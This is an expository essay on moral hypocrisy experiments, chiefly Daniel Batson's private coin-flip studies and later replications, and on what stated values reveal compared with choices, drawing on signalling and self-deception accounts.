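# Moral hypocrisy experiments and signalling accounts of professed values

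## What the gap between stated and practised values is

People often say that one thing is right and then do another. Psychologists study this gap mostly as hypocrisy. Economists tend to treat what people say as a signal to an audience and look at their choices instead. Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether anyone can act against what they think best. The American social psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues began publishing the best-known experiments on the subject in the late 1990s.

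In the basic moral hypocrisy experiment, a volunteer divides two tasks between herself and a stranger, who will never learn that another participant did the dividing. One task is easy and earns a ticket for a $30 raffle, and the other is dull and earns nothing. Suppose a volunteer named Ruth says that flipping a coin is the fair way to decide. Left alone with a coin, she flips it, it gives the good task to the stranger, and she takes the good task anyway. Her behaviour is not unusual. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) recounts an experiment in which nine in ten of the people who flipped the coin ended up with the good task, where a fair coin would have given it to about half.

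Ruth's statement about the coin is a professed value, meaning a value that a person states or endorses, whether or not they act on it. Her revealed preference is what her choices imply that she wants. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Hausman (2012) argues against the view that a preference is the ranking implicit in someone's choices. Choices can still be treated as evidence of what people want, even if they don't define it.

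Ruth's choice is harder to interpret as evidence than it looks, because preferring a raffle ticket to fairness doesn't fully explain it. She could have taken the good task and got the same ticket without flipping the coin. She flipped it first, so she wanted something that the flip gave her, and the main explanations of her behaviour disagree about what that was.

### Three readings of the case

On the most cynical reading, Ruth never held the value and only pretended to. She said that a coin flip is fair because that is what people say when an experimenter asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out an argument by the moral philosopher R. M. Hare that favours this reading. On Hare's account, a judgement such as "I ought to do this" is meant to guide conduct, so it has to answer the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself,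 "Let me do this." Nobody sincerely accepts a command to themselves and then fails to carry it out when they can. So if Ruth could have obeyed the coin and didn't, she did not really think that she ought to. Hare allowed that such a person may still use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what most people, or the people whose opinions carry weight, would say.

This argument proves too much, because it implies that everyone who stays on the couch when they think they should be grading papers is either helpless or insincere, which is hard to believe. Ruth's case is also hard to read as a performance, because a performance needs an audience and she was alone. May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, asks why people in her position fiddle with the coin flip when they could skip it. A defender of the performance reading can answer that if somebody later asks Ruth how she decided,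 she can truthfully say that she flipped a coin.

A kinder reading is that Ruth sincerely intended to abide by the coin, but self-interest overpowered her once it landed and she faced a real loss. Batson and Thompson named this "overpowered integrity" in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), and reported evidence for both it and hypocrisy.

Alternatively, Ruth may hold the value and have persuaded herself that she complied with it. She did flip a coin, and she may have decided that the first toss was practice, or never quite asked herself whether she had complied. May thinks much temptation works this way, with people rarely saying "to hell with what's right" and more often convincing themselves that the tempting option is justifiable, sometimes before they take it.

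These readings lead to different expectations. If Ruth was performing, she should stop bothering with the coin once she is sure nobody will ask about it. If self-interest overpowered her, she should have been willing to let the experimenter flip for her beforehand, and she should think badly of her choice afterwards. If she persuaded herself, she should think fairly well of it. Batson's group ran experiments along these lines. There is no reason to expect the same answer for everybody, and May suspects that most participants had several motives at once.

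### Moral hypocrisy and moral integrity

Batson's two central terms refer to motives. Moral hypocrisy is the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. Moral integrity is the motive to be moral as an end in itself. One person may obey the coin because the experimenter is watching, and another because it is fair. An observer can tell these motives apart only when people can look fair without being fair, and the experiment uses a private room to create that situation.

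If Ruth was performing, her motive was usually hypocrisy in this sense. If self-interest overpowered her, she had integrity, but not enough. Batson and May disagree about self-persuasion. Batson counts it as hypocrisy, with Ruth herself as the audience. May counts it as a sign of integrity, arguing that only somebody who cares about her principles would bother to justify herself in private, or feel guilty when she failed to. Batson's 2011 article *What's Wrong with Morality?* describes the evidence for moral hypocrisy as considerable and the evidence for moral integrity as very limited, an assessment that depends heavily on which of them is right. May's argument does establish that Ruth cares about something besides the raffle ticket. It is less clear that she cares about fairness, because she may want only to feel fair, which would give her a reason to avoid looking closely at the coin.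 If she wanted the division to be fair, she would have a reason to examine it.

Everyday usage of "hypocrisy" is looser than Batson's. In *Hypocrisy and culture*, Effron, Markus and colleagues (2019) distinguish a mismatch between words and deeds from hypocrisy, which they treat as the discrediting explanation that the person wanted to seem more virtuous than they are. In their example, an employee promotes safety rules that she privately ignores. She may want a promotion, or she may want to keep her colleagues out of trouble. She fails to practise a value she professes in both cases, but only the first motive makes her a hypocrite.

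Weakness of will is different. The philosopher Donald Davidson defined it, in outline, as intentionally doing one thing while believing that another is open to you and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. The definition doesn't mention appearances, so a smoker who lights up alone, cursing himself, is weak-willed even if he isn't trying to look good to anyone. Overpowered integrity will often be weakness of will, provided that Ruth still judges, as she overrides the coin, that she ought to obey it. If she has talked herself out of that judgement by then, Davidson's definition does not cover her. Weakness of will also need not look like a struggle. The philosopher J. L. Austin described calmly helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a formal dinner, perhaps against his principles. So an observer who saw Ruth override the coin without visible distress could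 not conclude that she had never cared.

Ordinary people draw this line too, though unevenly. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose gave 959 psychology students short stories and asked whether the person in each was a hypocrite. When an anti-drug campaigner with a severe back injury gave in to painkillers on a single day and never took them again, 12% called her a hypocrite. The figure was 46% when she became addicted, and 92% when she had no pain and took the pills because she liked how they made her feel. The students were harsher about a single lapse by a priest who preached against adultery. He resisted a married woman for months before sleeping with her once, and 83% called him a hypocrite. Some students applied the label even without deception. When a teacher who smoked was open about his habit while urging his students not to smoke, 39% called him a hypocrite, compared with 90% when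 he lied. The sample is narrow and the stories differ in more than one respect, so the spread matters more than the exact percentages.

Integrity also differs from altruism, which Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, defines as motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare, meaning that the person wants this for its own sake. If Ruth felt sorry for the stranger and handed over the good task without flipping, she would be acting altruistically but ignoring the equal chance that she had just called fair. In a review of *What's Wrong with Morality?*, the 2016 book in which Batson drew his work together, Carbonell explains that Batson recognises four motives behind helpful behaviour: one's own welfare, another person's, a group's, and the upholding of a principle. Batson counts only the last as moral, so his low estimate of integrity does not imply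 that people are unkind.

Carbonell doubts that the line between altruism and principle will hold, since Batson counts virtues as principles and compassion is a virtue. Whether someone who carries an old man's groceries acts from altruism or from a principle of compassion may then depend on how one words the motive. An old complaint is that principle is sometimes the worse motive. May discusses a man who visits a friend in hospital only because it is the right thing to do, when most people would rather he came because he cared about the friend. When someone divides tasks with a stranger, though, principle seems the natural motive to want, and May largely agrees.

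### Why words alone may not count for much

A signal is an act or statement from which an audience infers something it cannot observe directly. Listeners can't observe whether Ruth is fair-minded, but they can hear her say that fairness matters. Someone who cared only about the raffle ticket could say the same thing just as easily, and would also have a reason to. The statement therefore doesn't help listeners tell the two apart, which gives them grounds to discount it. Economists call a message like this, which requires no sacrifice to send and can't be checked, cheap talk. Openly giving up the good task would be more informative, because people who don't care about fairness would be less willing to make that sacrifice. Discounting Ruth's words is different from calling her a liar, since she may have meant them even though listeners can't tell.

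### What somebody might want to learn from Ruth

How far to discount stated values depends on what one is trying to find out. A learner is any person or system that infers values from what others say and do, such as a child or a newcomer to a country. The learner may want to predict what Ruth will do next time, to know what her community counts as right, or to know what Ruth would endorse if she had time to think and no prize at stake. People group all three together as someone's "values", but the same evidence can be good for one and nearly useless for another.

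Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the people who would obey a coin flip say it is fair, and that 90% of the people who would override it say so too. If a learner starts out 50% confident that Ruth would obey the coin, hearing her say the flip is fair should raise that confidence to about 51%. Now suppose that in communities that regard the flip as fair, 90% of members say so when asked, and that in other communities 20% do. Ruth's statement should then raise the learner's confidence that her community regards the flip as fair from 50% to about 82%.

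The asymmetry doesn't depend on Ruth's sincerity. People who want to look good have to say what their audience thinks is good, so even a thorough hypocrite has an incentive to describe the local standard accurately. Hare's speaker with the inverted commas is doing this. In some places, public statements may be meant mainly as descriptions of the local standard. Effron and colleagues describe the Japanese distinction between a front self (*omote*) and a back self (*ura*), both authentic. When the two conflict, people are expected to favour the front self.

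Statements can still mislead about a community's standard. In the coin experiments, participants first read that earlier participants had considered an equal chance the fairest method, so some of what they professed may only have repeated that view. If a hundred people are repeating what they believe the others think, the learner has far fewer than a hundred pieces of evidence.

What Ruth would endorse on reflection is the hardest of the three to establish, because neither her words nor her conduct settle it. She may care more about fairness than her conduct suggests, if self-interest overpowered her, but she may also care less than her words suggest, as Sie argues. In Sie's example, two people kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet within reach. Tossing a coin for it seems natural. But if one of them was there first and saw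 it alone, Sie thinks she has no obligation to share her luck with whoever turns up a moment later. It is unclear which case Ruth's resembles, since the other participant is out of sight and will never know about the choice, and Ruth is in a sense first on the scene. Perhaps she called the coin fair because the experimenter's question implied that some rule of fairness must apply, and perhaps on reflection she would say that flipping it was admirable but not required.

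If so, it's odd that she bothered to flip the coin, and odd that participants who simply took the good task tended to rate their choice as not very moral. Sie answers that calling a principle moral is enough to influence people who would not accept it on reflection. That may be right, but in the experiments Sie describes, nobody asked the participants to defend the equal-chance rule against cases like the bracelet, so we can only guess what they would think on reflection.

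Sie cites a 2009 study by Tanner and Carlston in which people predicted their own behaviour more accurately when researchers asked them separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they would actually do. People asked only "What would you do?" about a moral situation tend to answer for the ideal world. Asking Ruth both questions helps a learner predict her conduct better, though neither answer shows whether she would still hold her ideal after hearing an argument against it.

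## The private coin flip: Batson's experiments

Ruth's behaviour is modelled on *In a very different voice*, a paper that Batson and his colleagues published in June 1997. It reports three small experiments with 80 female undergraduates. Batson's group reused the procedure for years, usually changing one feature at a time.

### What a participant goes through

The experimenter tells the participant that the study is about the relation between rewards and performance. Another participant is supposedly taking part. One of them will do the task that earns raffle tickets, and the other will do the dull one.

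The experimenter then says that the study has a second purpose and that, as part of it, this participant will decide who does what. The experimenter adds that the other person will think chance decided and that the two will never meet, then leaves the participant alone to choose. The researchers invented the other person so that every participant would face the same choice.

Afterwards the participant answers questions about her decision. Among other things, she says what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been and rates how morally right her own way was on a scale from 1 to 9.

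Most of the selfish reasons for being fair are missing here, because the other person can't thank the participant, resent her or reciprocate. The experimenter has to know who got which task in order to run the rest of the session, so only the way the participant reached the decision stays hidden.

In the first of the three studies, the instructions didn't mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the good task, and only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. The people who took it rated their own morality 4.4 out of 9 on average, according to Sie, while the four who gave it away rated theirs above 8.

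Carbonell worries that experiments like this, in which people divide raffle tickets with a stranger in a laboratory, may feel like games, and people learn that the point of a game is to win. The low ratings count against this, because someone who thinks she has played a game well has no reason to give herself 4 out of 9. But she gave that rating only after the experimenter had brought up morality, and the question may have changed her view of a choice that had seemed innocent. In any case, the first study isn't much of a test of hypocrisy, because nobody had mentioned a standard before the choice.

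### Adding the coin

In the second study, the researchers brought up fairness before participants assigned the tasks. A new group of 20 read that most participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the good task, for instance by flipping a coin. The experimenter supplied a coin in a plastic pouch. Participants could choose whether to use it, and they still decided who got which task.

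Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of them took the good task. Nine of the ten who didn't flip it also took the good task. That made 18 out of 20, compared with 16 out of 20 when the instructions didn't mention fairness, a difference too small to mean much. If all ten flippers had followed the coin, only about five of them would have taken the good task, and the total would have been about 14.

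### How many people overrode the coin

Nobody in the 1997 study watched the coin land, so the researchers couldn't tell which flippers had cheated, and the share who did has to be calculated.

Let s be the share of all flippers who take the good task. A fair coin gives the good task to half of them, and assume that all of these winners take it. The other half lose. Let r be the share of losers who take the good task anyway, which is the override rate. Then

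s = 1/2 + r/2, and therefore r = 2s − 1.

When the share of flippers who take the good task (s) is 90%, the share of losers who take it anyway (r) is 80%. In a group of ten, five people win and take the good task, four lose and take it, and one loses and gives it away.

It seems safe to assume that every winner took the good task. If some didn't, more losers must have taken it, and the true override rate is higher than the formula gives. For example, if only 90% of winners took it, the override rate would be 90%.

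The bigger problem is that half of the flippers would win only on average, and ten fair flips split exactly five and five only about a quarter of the time. If seven people had won, two of the three losers would have cheated. The standard 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55.5% to nearly 100%, which implies an override rate between 11% and nearly 100%.

The study does establish that somebody cheated. If ten people each flip a fair coin, the chance that it favours at least nine of them is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Honest confusion about which side of the coin stood for whom doesn't explain the result either, since it should have helped the other person as often as the participant. *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999) reports a later experiment in which Batson's group got an unfair result even with a clearly labelled coin.

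Four cheaters out of 20 is less dramatic than nine out of ten. Nine people took the good task without flipping the coin. They acted selfishly, but they didn't go through the motions of a fair procedure first, so they are weaker examples of hypocrisy. Only a minority of the participants overrode the coin, and the finding matters because so few of the losers seem to have obeyed it. Carbonell reports a similar range from Batson's 2016 book. In the studies he cites, between 10% and 32% of participants show moral integrity, meaning they divide things fairly even though they could get away with less.

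### What the flip did for people's opinion of themselves

The nine people who flipped the coin and took the good task rated the morality of their action at 7.11 on average, while the nine who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56. In both groups, the other person was left with the dull task.

The 1997 ratings don't show whether flipping a coin made the cheaters feel good about themselves. Some of those nine people had won fairly and were entitled to a high rating, and they could have pulled up the average. An average of 7.11 across nine people is a total of 64 points. If five of them won honestly and all gave themselves a 9, the four cheaters must have averaged 4.75, which is still higher than 3.56. If six won honestly, the three cheaters could have averaged as little as 3.33, which would mean flipping did not raise their ratings.

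Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), secretly observed the participants to learn who had cheated, and found no support for the objection that the honest winners explain the high ratings.

### Accepting someone else's decision

The third study replaced the coin flip with another fair method. Each of the remaining 40 women could accept the assignment that the experimenter had made, and they were significantly more likely to do so when it gave them the good task.

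This design has an advantage over the coin flip because participants can't misread the result or secretly toss again. If letting the experimenter decide is fair, it's fair whichever way the decision goes, so people who cared only about the method should have accepted it equally often in both cases. The researchers could also compare the two groups directly, without assuming anything about coins.

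The study shows that people relied on a fair procedure more when it suited them. It is weaker evidence that they were trying to look fair. A participant who rejects an assignment she doesn't like isn't hiding anything, and the experimenter would presumably notice. Those who accepted a good assignment got the ticket and a clear conscience, but they would have got both if they had cared about fairness, too.

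### Higher stakes, and a partner who finds out

Batson (2008) reviewed a decade of these experiments in *Moral masquerades*, published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. Three variations changed the reasons a participant might have for flipping the coin or following its result.

In one of them, participants could win something but also risked electric shocks for poor performance. In another, the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned. In a third, participants first stated how important it was to assign the tasks fairly. The table shows the results next to those of the 1997 study. The last two columns are calculated from the first two using the formula above, with the same assumptions. For the experiment in which the other participant would find out, Batson puts the share who flipped at 90% and Sie puts it at 80%, so the table gives a range.

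| Version | Flipped the coin | Flippers who took the good task | Override rate | Share of all participants who lost the flip and took the good task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and fairness sentence only (1997) | 50% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Electric shocks | 30% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Partner will know | 80–90% | 89% | 78% | 31–35% |
| Importance of fairness stated first | 83% | 93% | 86% | 36% |

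The groups were small, so the differences between the override rates don't mean much. In every version, about nine in ten flippers or more took the good task. The share of people who flipped varied much more.

Fewer people flipped the coin when losing could mean shocks, and this is the result that is hardest to explain if flipping is only for show. Someone who plans to ignore the coin if it goes against her loses nothing by flipping it, however unpleasant the alternative is. So if everyone who flipped in 1997 had planned to do that, the threat of shocks should not have changed how many people flipped. Perhaps some people flip because they mean to obey the coin, and don't want to take the risk when losing could hurt. Or perhaps the shocks make it easier to justify looking after oneself, so people don't need a coin flip as a cover.

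An unpublished study described by Sie helps to separate these possibilities. Participants who wanted a coin flip could have the experimenter do it for them. Of those who chose to use the coin, 80% preferred this, even though they could then no longer override the result. When poor performance on the dull task would bring mild but uncomfortable shocks, the figure fell to 25%, and half of the participants gave themselves the good task without a coin flip.

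Asking the experimenter to flip the coin is more public than flipping it alone, so a wish to look good may explain part of the 80%. But a participant who cared only about the ticket and her reputation could have flipped the coin herself and taken the ticket whichever way it landed. Letting the experimenter flip it left her with only an even chance of the ticket. It seems that many people who choose to use the coin do intend to abide by it, at least when the stakes are low and they haven't seen how it lands.

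Participants who decide alone may cheat because they aren't thinking about what other people expect of them. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation and found no support for it. When they told participants that their partner would find out, at least four in five flipped the coin, but those who flipped still took the good task 89% of the time.

Informing the partner probably increased the amount of cheating. In the 1997 study, an estimated one participant in five lost a flip and took the good task anyway. With an informed partner it was about one in three, mostly because many more people flipped. The partner would hear that the assignment was by coin, which was true in a sense, but could not find out that the participant had lost the flip. Similarly, when participants first stated the importance of fairness, more of them used the fair procedure than in 1997, but hardly any seem to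 have accepted an unfavourable result.

This affects how much a learner can infer from watching people. An observer who counted only coin flips would conclude that an audience, or a reminder about fairness, makes people much fairer, even though neither led the people who flipped to assign the raffle tickets more fairly. If one person flipped the coin and took the good task, the observer could not tell from those two facts whether she had won the flip.

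### Which people flip

Batson's group also asked whether some kinds of people were more honest with the coin. Participants who scored higher on personal responsibility were more likely to flip it. The correlation was 0.40, which is fairly strong for a personality measure predicting a single act. But among those who flipped, the scores did not predict who would abide by the result. Batson, Thompson and Chen found the same pattern in 2002.

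Taken at face value, this suggests that self-reports are a poor way to identify fair people. People who describe themselves as responsible would take more trouble to appear fair, but would be no fairer when fairness is against their interests.

There are two reasons to be careful with the second half of the finding. When nine in ten flippers take the good task, a questionnaire can't predict much about who will give it away. Taking the good task after a flip is also a poor measure of dishonesty, because it includes everyone who won the flip. Even if responsible people were somewhat more likely to obey the coin, the difference would be very hard to see in a sample of ten or 20 flippers. The link with flipping is better supported, because flippers and non-flippers are easy to tell apart and there were enough of both.

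### Imagining oneself in the other's place

The Golden Rule's remedy is to imagine being the person on the receiving end. Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested it in two experiments in *As you would have them do unto you* (2003), this time with men as well as women.

The first used the familiar choice between two tasks. Some participants imagined themselves in the other person's place before deciding, which did little to make their decisions fairer. Others imagined how the other person felt, and more of them gave the good task to the other participant, though this effect had little to do with the coin. Among those in this second group who assigned the tasks without flipping, only 27% took the good one for themselves, compared with 90% of those who skipped the coin in the 1997 study.

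The researchers attributed the change to increased empathy, which in Batson's terms makes it altruism rather than moral integrity. The other person still benefited, so someone with a broader view of morality than Batson's might consider this the most successful thing his group ever tried.

The second experiment gave participants a different choice. They started with an assignment that gave them a large reward and the other person nothing, and they could keep it or switch to one that gave both a moderate reward. Here, imagining oneself in the other's place made switching more likely. Of the participants who had done so, 83% switched, compared with 38% of those who had not.

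It isn't clear why imagining the other person's position failed in the first experiment and succeeded in the second, since the two situations differ in several ways. In the second, the inequality already existed and favoured the participant, so imagining the other person's position meant imagining getting nothing while somebody else did very well. In the first, both people started equal, and imagining wanting the good task may only have reminded participants that they wanted it too. Being fair also meant giving up less in the second experiment, because a participant who switched still got a reward, whereas one who obeyed a losing coin in the first got nothing.

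The second experiment also offered no way to look fair while keeping the advantage. A participant could keep the larger reward or share, and she would know which she had done. Even among those who hadn't done the exercise, 38% chose to share, more than the estimated 20% of losing flippers who obeyed the coin in 1997. The two figures come from different procedures and can't be compared closely, but they fit the suspicion that the coin itself caused part of the unfairness in the coin experiments by giving people a way to look fair. Batson was not much encouraged, and in 2008 he still described the effects of taking the other person's perspective as limited.

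## Why people who flip the coin ignore it

A participant who overrides the coin is alone in the room, so she may mainly need to convince herself that she is moral. In 1999, Batson and colleagues considered two ways she could do this after acting unfairly. She could misread her act as fair, for instance by losing track of which side of the coin stood for her, or she could see clearly what she had done but avoid comparing it with what she thinks is right.

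### Labels and mirrors

Someone who flips an unlabelled coin can decide after it lands which side was theirs. The researchers therefore labelled the coin, with one side giving the good task to the participant and the other giving it to the other person. Of the people who flipped the labelled coin, 86% took the good task. If half of them lost the flip, 72% of the losers overrode the result. Confusion about the sides can't explain that, but people who lost could still reinterpret the flip in other ways, such as deciding that they had meant best of three.

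To test whether people avoid the comparison, the researchers put a mirror in front of participants. Psychologists in the 1970s had found that people cheat less when they can see themselves, and thought that a mirror draws attention to the gap between one's conduct and one's standards. With the mirror, half of the flippers took the good task, as expected from a fair coin. Sie adds that among participants who skipped the coin, 62% took the good task, down from 90% in the 1997 study.

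In a third study the researchers used the mirror again but didn't mention fairness before the choice, and people facing the mirror acted less morally. Their standards also moved towards their conduct. When asked afterwards for the most moral way to assign the tasks, four said to take the good one oneself, five said there was no morally right way, three said to use a random method, and three said to give the good task away. These are Sie's counts, which add up to 15, although she puts the group at 14. In 1997, only one participant in 20 had called taking the good task the moral choice.

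Batson's group read this as another kind of hypocrisy, in which people who can't avoid looking at a moral standard, and haven't yet committed to one, pick one that suits them. If that's right, people asked about their values just after a tempting choice may defend the choice instead.

### What the cheats did with the coin

In a 2002 study, Batson and colleagues had an observer watch participants through a tiny opening in the paper covering the room's window. They coloured the labels on the coin so the observer could tell the sides apart. Of the 44 participants, 16 cheated. Five lost the flip but took the good task anyway, seven rigged the flip, and four claimed to have flipped the coin when they hadn't.

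Counting those four, 32 people used the coin or said they had, and 27 of them got the good task. That is 84%, or 82% without the invented flips, and the difference from the 86% Batson printed in his 2008 review is too small to matter. The 32 include 11 honest winners and five people who gave the good task away, presumably after losing. So about as many people followed the coin when they lost as openly defied it, and most of the cheating took some other form.

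The cheats rated the morality of their choice at 5.56 out of 9 on average, almost halfway between people who took the good task without flipping (3.89) and honest winners (7.45). If the cheats had fully believed that they were being fair, they should have scored about as high as the honest winners. If flipping the coin had not affected how they judged themselves, they should have scored about as low as the people who skipped it. Perhaps each of them half believed they were being fair, or perhaps some were entirely convinced and others not at all. The average is consistent with both.

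Self-deception also explains some ways of cheating better than others. Someone who ignores a losing toss might tell herself that it didn't count. It is hard to rig a toss without realizing it, and harder still to believe mistakenly that one has tossed a coin.

### A larger test of the mirror

The mirror experiment is the main evidence that people avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, but only ten participants flipped the coin in front of the mirror, as Defever (2016) points out in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*. The 95% confidence interval for five out of ten runs from about 19% to 81%.

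Defever repeated the procedure with 161 students for a master's thesis at Michigan State University, consulting Batson and using the original materials, including the sentence about fairness and a labelled coin. Students made their choice in a soundproofed booth, where a camera recorded how the coin landed. They faced no mirror, one large mirror, or that mirror with 12 more around them.

Defever had a different idea of why a mirror might work. Early humans rarely saw their own reflections, but they had good reason to notice other people's eyes, since an onlooker might punish them. A figure in a mirror might therefore feel like a witness. In Defever's model the value of acting selfishly is

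EU = b(1 − p) + cp,

where b is the benefit of getting away with it, p is the chance of being caught, and c is the cost of punishment, a negative number. More mirrors should raise p and make people fairer. They didn't:

| Mirrors | Participants | Flipped the coin | Flippers who took the good task | All participants who took the good task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 28 (51%) | 19 (68%) | 41 (75%) |
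| One | 51 | 33 (65%) | 24 (73%) | 36 (71%) |
| Thirteen | 55 | 20 (36%) | 14 (70%) | 43 (78%) |

The rate of flipping was higher in one mirror condition and lower in the other than with no mirror, but neither difference was significant. Among students who flipped in front of a single mirror, 24 of 33 took the good task. A fair coin would give the good task to at least that many less than 1% of the time.

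Defever meant the mirrors to stand in for onlookers, but they also let students see themselves, so the result counts against Batson's explanation of the mirror too. It isn't conclusive, because Defever didn't measure whether the mirrors made anybody more self-aware, and excluded 37 of the original 198 students, mostly for incomplete answers or for failing a check. Defever also suggests that c may have been close to zero, because students don't expect a university laboratory to punish them. In that case, even a convincing witness wouldn't have changed much. That would reconcile the result with the onlooker theory, but not with Batson's, which doesn't depend on punishment.

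How surprising the 1999 mirror result is depends on how many flippers normally take the good task. If 86% do, chance alone would produce five or fewer out of ten less than 1% of the time. If 70% do, as in the thesis, it would happen about 15% of the time even if the mirror had no effect, so chance now seems the more likely explanation.

The thesis also allows a direct check on the override rate, which the 1997 study could only estimate. Sixteen students lost the flip and took the good task anyway. Defever doesn't print the number of losers, but the average morality ratings (7.05 for all 81 flippers, 7.55 for winners and 6.46 for losers) imply that there were about 37. That means about 43% of losers cheated. The formula 2s − 1 gives a similar figure, 41%, which is about half the 80% it gave for the ten flippers of 1997.

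The cheats' opinion of themselves is less striking here as well. They rated their morality at 5.06, against 4.32 for students who took the good task without flipping, and with only 16 cheats the gap could easily be chance. Thirteen of the 16 still said that the most moral method was to flip the coin or to give the good task away, and the other three said that the decision had nothing to do with morality. So most of them hadn't changed their moral standard to fit their conduct, and they rated themselves as middling by that standard.

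### Whether they meant to cheat all along

People may flip the coin intending to ignore it if they lose, without deceiving themselves. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) defend this view in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 participants. They adapted Batson's design to the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division.

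According to a 2013 seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute, 26 of 64 dictators flipped a coin, and all 26 ended up with the outcome that favoured them. If all 26 had flipped honestly, the chance of this would be about one in 67 million. In another study, only four of 32 participants used a coin whose result they could not rig.

Their argument rests mainly on the low take-up, because only someone who plans to cheat has an obvious reason to avoid a coin whose result she must follow. The researchers also found that people who hid behind the coin tended to value conformity, or meeting other people's expectations, and took this as a sign that the hypocrites cared about how they looked to others. People who acted with integrity scored higher on universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of people in general.

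A conference version by Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch (2013) includes a fourth study, in which hypocrisy fell once people knew how common it was. This would make sense if people flip the coin to impress, since a flip won't impress anyone who knows how many flippers cheat. But learning how common hypocrisy was might also have shamed people, which would fit other explanations just as well.

But preferring the riggable coin doesn't prove that someone plans to cheat. Ruth might not know how she'll react to losing. She may hope to obey the coin and still be glad that nothing forces her to. The questionnaire evidence is more indirect, because someone who values conformity may want to think of herself as a rule follower, as well as wanting others to think so.

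Dale Miller of Stanford University and a co-author argue that most people who flip the coin do so honestly and change their minds only when they lose. *We All Want to Be Good*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the co-author, describes their four studies. In one, people rated how happy they would be with different outcomes on a seven-point scale. They rated winning the better task by a coin flip highest, at 5.91, and losing it by a flip lowest, at 3.58. Taking it without flipping scored 5.24. A flip offers the chance of getting the better task with a clear conscience, which taking it outright can't.

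By those ratings, someone who means to obey the coin can expect an average happiness of (5.91 + 3.58)/2, or about 4.75, which is less than the 5.24 from taking the task. So people who care only about how happy the result will make them shouldn't accept a binding coin flip. Yet in the second study 495 of 804 participants, or 62%, let an automatic randomiser make a final decision about who would get a task with a possible $10 bonus. Many of them must have either cared about fairness for its own sake or overrated their luck.

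In the fourth study, participants could choose whether to use a randomiser and could ignore its result. About 54% used it. When it went against them, most went on to assign the tasks, and about half of these gave themselves the good one. Others went back and un-clicked the randomiser, as if they had never used it, and then took the good task. Participants whom the randomiser had favoured were much less likely to un-click it, so carelessness doesn't explain the un-clicking.

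The un-clicking is a problem for the theory that the flip is a cover story, because these participants gave up the cover story. But they were using a computer and may have suspected that it had recorded their loss. A participant alone with a coin doesn't have that worry and can pretend that the coin landed the other way. Un-clicking may have been the closest these participants could come to doing that.

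In Miller's study 62% accepted a binding coin, compared with 13% in the dictator game. Differences between the experiments could explain some of this gap. Miller's participants had just read that people consider a coin toss the fairest method, and they risked losing only the chance of a bonus, while a dictator gives up money directly. In the unpublished study from Batson's group, far fewer coin users would let the experimenter flip once shocks were possible, so willingness to be bound depends on what one might lose. Perhaps many people want to be fair when they have little to lose, and a smaller group never intends to be. The four people in the 2002 study who reported a flip they hadn't made belong in the second group, since they passed up the chance to win the toss fairly.

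### Whether there was anything to cheat on

All of these explanations assume that a participant who ignores the coin has broken a rule she accepts. Sie doubts this, because the equal-chance rule may not apply here, or may describe only what would be admirable.

In one of Sie's variations on the bracelet example, two people kneel down together but a cereal box hides the bracelet from one of them, so the other can claim it without awkwardness. If the person behind the box is a close friend, claiming it becomes awkward again. On Sie's account, the pressure to share comes from an equal claim that neither person can plausibly deny. Batson's participant never meets the other person, so she can quite easily deny that the other has an equal claim.

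The researchers' measure of morality doesn't help settle this. Defever used Batson's wording and asked students to rate whether the way they had assigned the tasks was morally right, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("yes, totally"). The scale has no obvious place for a choice that is permissible but not admirable. A student who took the good task openly and gave herself a 4 might have meant that she had done wrong, or only that she could have done better.

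Sie also interprets the third 1999 study differently from Batson's group, who thought that people in front of the mirror invented a convenient standard. She suggests that greater self-awareness may have given them a more accurate view of what morality requires of them, which in this case isn't much. An experiment by DeScioli and colleagues (2014), described by Defever, favours Batson's reading. People tended to call pay by effort fairer when it would earn them more, and equal pay fairer when that would. These judgements conflict, so they can't all reflect a more accurate view of fairness.

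Miller's third study gives Sie's objection some support. Participants thought that ignoring a coin flip was easier to justify when the flip had been optional than when it had been compulsory. Many people therefore seem to feel that a voluntary flip leaves them free to choose. They might still be uncomfortable telling the other person that they had ignored it, and most of the students in the thesis who cheated still named an even-handed method, or giving the good task away, as the most moral choice. Like Batson's participants, though, these students had first read that other people favoured an equal chance.

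### Cheating within limits

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a more general theory in 2008, called self-concept maintenance. It holds that people want to gain by cheating but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without thinking worse of themselves. Economists have formal models of a similar trade-off. Applied to the coin, self-concept maintenance would mean that a flip only has to make taking the good task feel less bad than taking it without flipping, even if it doesn't completely fool anybody.

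If people cheat only as much as their self-image allows, thinking about honesty should make them cheat less. Mazar and her colleagues tested this with 229 people, who wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or the titles of ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Two people chosen at random would receive $10 for every grid they said they had solved. Half of the participants tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check their score.

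Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. When the researchers could check, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12, respectively. Listing the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

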